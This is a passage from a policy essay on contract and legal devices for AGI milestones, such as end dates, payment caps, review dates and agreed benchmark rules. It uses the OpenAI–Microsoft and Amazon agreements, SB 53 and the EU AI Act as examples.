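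New hidden questions make memorization harder. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing a fixed share of a benchmark's questions in every round. Question writers would publish hashes in advance so that nobody could alter a question after seeing the answers, and outsiders could inspect the questions once they were retired. The paper also proposes adjusting scores so that rounds remain comparable.

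The adjustment also needs a registered rule. Suppose a contract requires 70% on the 2026 questions, and five older models score an average of eight points lower on the 2027 questions. The simplest adjustment lowers the pass mark to 62%. If the contract didn't name the five models in advance, whoever made the adjustment could choose models that produced a pass mark that suited them better.

An evaluator may need to change more than the questions, for example after finding a flaw in the grading. *Located but Not Releasable* allowed changes to its plan only before the data they covered had been produced, and never allowed lowering a threshold after seeing the data. For registered reports, *Practical routes to preregistration* says that later changes must be minor and need an editor's approval.

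A milestone contract would need a stricter rule, because a lab may know how its unreleased models perform long before any official result. An amendment could apply only to systems whose training starts after both parties have agreed to it, and neither party could propose one while a declaration was under review. The parties would occasionally have to keep using a test they both knew was flawed, but otherwise one of them could fix the test already knowing how much money it would gain or lose from the change.

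If the evaluator scores systems under both the old and new rules for a year after an amendment, the contract has to specify which result counts when they disagree. The old rules are the safer default because they keep either party from gaining immediately from the change. The exception is when the old test has leaked, so the registration could provide, for example, that the old result doesn't count if the system scores more than ten points higher on the old questions than on new ones of the same difficulty.

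## End dates, caps and contracts without capability milestones

Agreeing on a test in advance does not change how much money is at stake. A test that two companies agreed on in 2026 may be a poor one by 2029, but this matters less if little money still depends on it. Contracts and laws can limit what depends on a milestone in four ways.

| Device | How it works | Effect on the stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
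| End date | A right or payment ends on a fixed day, whatever AI can do by then | Shrinks as the date approaches |
| Review date | Someone must reconsider the definition by a fixed day, while the right or duty continues | Stays the same, but the parties now have a date on which to fight over the wording |
| Cap | One party never pays the other more than a fixed total | Cannot exceed the unpaid part of the total |
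| Removal of the milestone | Payments continue, but no longer depend on what AI can do | Disappears from the contract, though not from the stock market |

End dates and review dates are both sunset terms, and people often confuse them. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes a sunset provision, which ends a statute on a stated date unless lawmakers renew it, from a general sunset law, which requires lawmakers to regularly review and reauthorize agencies or programs.

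### The declaration model with an end date and a cap

The hypothetical lab described earlier pays an investor $6 billion a year, and would lose another $6 billion if it declared AGI and the declaration failed in court. With four years left, it needed a chance of success above 20% for declaring AGI to be financially worthwhile. With one year left, a successful declaration saves only $6 billion, so the chance must be above 6 / (6 + 6), or 50%.

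Suppose the contract also caps the lab's total payments at $15 billion. The lab can't save more than it still has to pay, so it saves $6 billion for each remaining year or the unpaid part of the cap, whichever is smaller.

| Years left | Saving, end date only | Chance needed | Saving, end date and cap | Chance needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | $24 billion | 20% | $15 billion | 29% |
| 3 | $18 billion | 25% | $9 billion | 40% |
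| 2 | $12 billion | 33% | $3 billion | 67% |
| 1 | $6 billion | 50% | Nothing | Declaring never pays |

The cap matters more if the lab is growing quickly. Suppose its revenue doubles every year and its four yearly payments are $6 billion, $12 billion, $24 billion and $48 billion. More than half the money is then due in the last year. With only an end date, the lab needs a 6% chance of success at the start of the contract and only 11% when one year is left. With the $15 billion cap, it finishes paying before the end of the second year and has no reason to declare AGI after that.

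End dates and caps work only if a failed declaration has a fixed cost. If courts set damages in proportion to the money in dispute, say at a quarter of it, the lab needs a 20% chance of success to break even, however little time or money is left. A cap also has to be lower than what the lab would otherwise pay. A $30 billion cap would not affect the lab with steady revenue, which would pay only $24 billion without one.

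### Dates and caps between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft already had an end date while the AGI clause was in force. Microsoft (2025) said in January 2025 that the contract, including the revenue share and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology, ran through 2030.

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods was to last until AGI was declared or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. A declaration in January 2026 could have shortened that access by five years, compared with one year for a declaration in January 2030. Microsoft would therefore have had less to lose from a declaration as 2030 approached, even if the definition of AGI had not improved.

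The published terms gave no such date for the revenue share, though OpenAI announced that the payments would be "made over a longer period of time". *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft*, by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, put the new end date at 2032.

If OpenAI had been paying the model's assumed $6 billion a year, moving the end date from 2030 to 2032 would have increased what it saved by a successful declaration in January 2026 from $30 billion to $42 billion. The chance of success it needed to make a declaration worthwhile would have fallen from about 17% to 12.5%. The agreement that added an independent panel may therefore also have given OpenAI more reason to attempt a declaration. It would not have done so if the companies had spread the same total over more years, which is another possible reading of the announcement.

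The April 2026 terms removed the milestone, so Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI (Quartz, 2026). In the model, the saving from a declaration falls to zero, so OpenAI would gain nothing under the contract even from a declaration that was certain to stand.

According to The Standard's *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at US$38 billion*, The Information reported the unpublished cap on the payments as $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement, and Reuters could not immediately verify the figure. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach the cap after earning a total of $190 billion in revenue. The lab in the model would take more than six years to reach it if its revenue stayed flat, but would reach it in the third year if its revenue doubled annually.

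Because the payments no longer depend on AGI, this cap does not affect OpenAI's reasons to declare AGI. The Information's report suggested that a known maximum could instead help OpenAI make its case to investors before a share listing. The new terms create a smaller conflict of interest. If OpenAI has not reached the cap by the end of 2030, each dollar of revenue it records in January 2031 instead of December 2030 saves it 20 cents. Auditors have long experience of checking when a company earned its revenue, so this conflict should be easier to police than one over AGI, which nobody has experience of certifying.

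A cap also lasts only as long as both parties want it. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, and a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a $13 billion total investment. GeekWire, reporting on testimony in Musk's lawsuit, noted that a footnote to the memo showed a 20% annual increase from 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years. The companies removed the caps on Microsoft's returns in the 2025 restructuring.

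### Running out the clock

An end date makes premature declarations less attractive, but it can also deter correct ones. With a year left, the lab in the model would not declare AGI if it thought its chance of winning in court was 45%, even if it sincerely believed it had built AGI, because it would do better to keep paying until the contract expired.

The investor can make this worse by prolonging the dispute. Suppose a panel takes nine months to reach a verdict and the lab must keep making payments in the meantime, without a refund. A declaration at the start of the last year saves only the final three months' payments, or $1.5 billion, so the lab needs an 80% chance of success for declaring to be worthwhile. Each extra month the investor spends requesting documents is worth $500 million to it. The contract could prevent this by applying the verdict from the day of the declaration and making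 the investor repay whatever it had received since.

When a milestone releases money instead of stopping it, the claimant has to hurry and the payer gains from delay. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the letter that governed its $35 billion commitment to OpenAI, ended Amazon's obligation at the close of 2028. Amazon had five business days to pay after OpenAI reported the secret milestone. A notice that arrived on Thursday, December 21, 2028 would have made the money due on December 29, but one that arrived a day later would have made it due on January 2, 2029, after the obligation had ended. That one-day delay could have lost OpenAI the $35 billion, unless the withheld parts of the letter dealt with this case.

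If OpenAI's shares had fallen below the agreed price, Amazon would have had a strong reason to dispute a notice that arrived shortly before the cutoff. After that date, the letter preserved liability only for a "willful and material breach". OpenAI might have had to prove that Amazon had refused to pay in bad faith, and Amazon could plausibly have replied that it honestly thought OpenAI had missed the milestone.

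Amazon finished paying 29 months before the deadline. According to a Financial Times report relayed in Chinese by 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, OpenAI had by then neither listed its shares nor achieved the required AI breakthrough. Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI's April renegotiation with Microsoft allowed Amazon to supply OpenAI with cloud services. If the report's unnamed sources are right, the milestone did not affect when OpenAI received the money.

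### Review dates in law

Lawmakers cannot easily put an end date on a safety duty, since the danger may still be there when the duty expires. They tend to use review dates instead.

California's SB 53 has the stricter timetable of the two main examples. The Department of Technology must make its first yearly recommendation on the law's definitions by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether a developer could tell before training a model that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. But the threshold of 10²⁶ operations stays in force until the legislature changes it.

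The EU's AI Act has no fixed date for revisiting its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission must amend the figure "when necessary" to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, and it largely decides for itself when that is. It must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years afterwards. If efficiency improved threefold a year, as in the earlier example, then after four years developers could match a model at today's threshold with one eighty-first of the computing power.

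The Commission's power to change the figure does have a time limit. It lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects.

There is no public sign that either threshold had changed by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about California, where the first recommendation was not yet due. The Commission had been able to act for more than two years, though it may reasonably have wanted to see how the rules worked before changing them.

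A private contract with a review date needs a rule for what happens if the parties can't agree. Suppose a lab and its investor must renew their definition of AGI in 2028. If the definition and its trigger lapse without agreement, the investor can keep its payments by refusing every proposal. If the old definition continues, whichever company prefers it can refuse to discuss a new one. Either rule gives one side a veto, and the companies will probably know which side by the time they sign.

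### Do sunset clauses lead to real reviews?

Legislatures have used sunset terms for decades, so there is some evidence on whether anyone reconsiders a rule when its end date arrives. Texas has one of the more thorough systems. The Knee Regulatory Research Center describes how each state agency first evaluates itself, and then the staff of the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission analyze its performance and costs and whether the state still needs it. The commission also holds public hearings.

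Sunset laws have had mixed results across American states, according to *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, from the Archbridge Institute, a US think tank. The paper suggests that the first reviews probably removed agencies of little value, and that the remaining agencies then learned how to survive reviews, which became routine. By the 1990s several states had repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with milder audits. AI developers could similarly learn what a yearly review of thresholds requires of them, especially if the same few officials conduct it each time.

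Israel provides a better test of whether temporary laws end. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, examined how the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, had used temporary laws since its first term. These laws grew from 3.49% of all legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of them had expired, contrary to the common assumption that lawmakers nearly always renew them.

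Bar-Siman-Tov nonetheless found a large gap between practice and the theory that legislatures use temporary laws to experiment and learn what works. The high rate of expiry is consistent with that gap, because a law that responds to a particular emergency may expire when the emergency ends, without anyone having studied its effects. The rate also comes from only one parliament, and a legislature with different habits might renew far more of its temporary laws.

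Some Israeli provisions did survive without much scrutiny. Shomrim's *The political turmoil*, a news report, quotes a critic of a temporary firearms provision who complained that lawmakers had renewed it "again and again without anyone collecting data". The US Congress did something similar with the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sixteen provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made fourteen permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

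Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny*, which concentrates on emergency laws, treats the quality of reviews as central to whether sunset provisions work. The quality of a review of an AI threshold depends largely on whether reviewers have the right data. California's officials could not judge whether 10²⁶ is still a sensible figure without knowing what models just below it can do. The developers of those models hold most of this data, and SB 53 places few duties on developers below the threshold.

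The evidence therefore supports end dates more strongly than review dates. An end date can stop a rule even if nobody prepares for it, whereas the value of a review depends on the work put into it. This favors end dates for payments between companies. The case for them is weaker for safety duties, because letting a duty lapse by accident could do more harm than renewing it out of habit.

### Should contracts drop the milestone altogether?

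Companies can avoid most of these problems by leaving AI's abilities out of the contract, as SoftBank and Nvidia reportedly planned to do when they scheduled installments for their investments in OpenAI. Microsoft and OpenAI made the case for this in April 2026, when they said the "greater predictability" of their amended agreement would help them build and operate AI platforms at scale.

This argument is substantial because the two companies had made very large commitments to each other. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reported that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. Data centers take years to build and pay for, so a company planning them would reasonably prefer that its rights to its largest customer's technology not depend on how a panel interpreted an unpublished definition.

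The technology journalist Steven Levy, by contrast, regretted the loss of the AGI clause. There are two main reasons to share that regret.

One drawback of a fixed end date is that, unlike a capability milestone, it can't adjust to how quickly AI develops, which nobody knew when the companies signed. Microsoft's license runs through 2032. If OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that plainly meets its charter's definition of AGI, Microsoft could keep using it for more than four years, although the clause was originally meant to withhold such a system from investors. If AI progress stalls, the license will still end in 2032, even though there will be no AGI to protect.

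The other reason is that the clause could have benefited people outside the contract. It gave OpenAI a reason to make a formal finding about AGI and, in its last version, required independent experts to check that finding. Microsoft also had a financial stake in the answer, so it would have looked hard for weaknesses in OpenAI's evidence. Once the companies settled their differences, nobody had to make or check such a finding, and OpenAI never had to defend Greg Brockman's remarks about the AGI era to anyone.

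But outsiders could never have relied on the clause, because the companies could delete it whenever they both agreed, and they did. Amazon's letter to OpenAI explicitly excludes third-party beneficiaries and allows only the parties to enforce it. People who want AGI to trigger public protections need a law or a binding commitment that two companies can't cancel between themselves.

No such law exists in the EU, California or New York, where the main rules for advanced models depend on computing power, revenue and particular dangers. Those rules may be enough to deal with the dangers. OpenAI delayed and restricted Astra because of its hacking ability, without needing to decide whether it was AGI. The loss is greater for people who think control over AGI is itself a public question, because no authority in those places is responsible for deciding when it has become urgent.

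OpenAI could restore some of what the clause offered without bringing back the payments. The board of its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, could rule each year on whether any of the company's systems meets the charter's definition and publish its reasons. Ruling that one does would no longer save the company billions in revenue share, but the foundation owns shares in the company, so it would still have a stake in how investors reacted.
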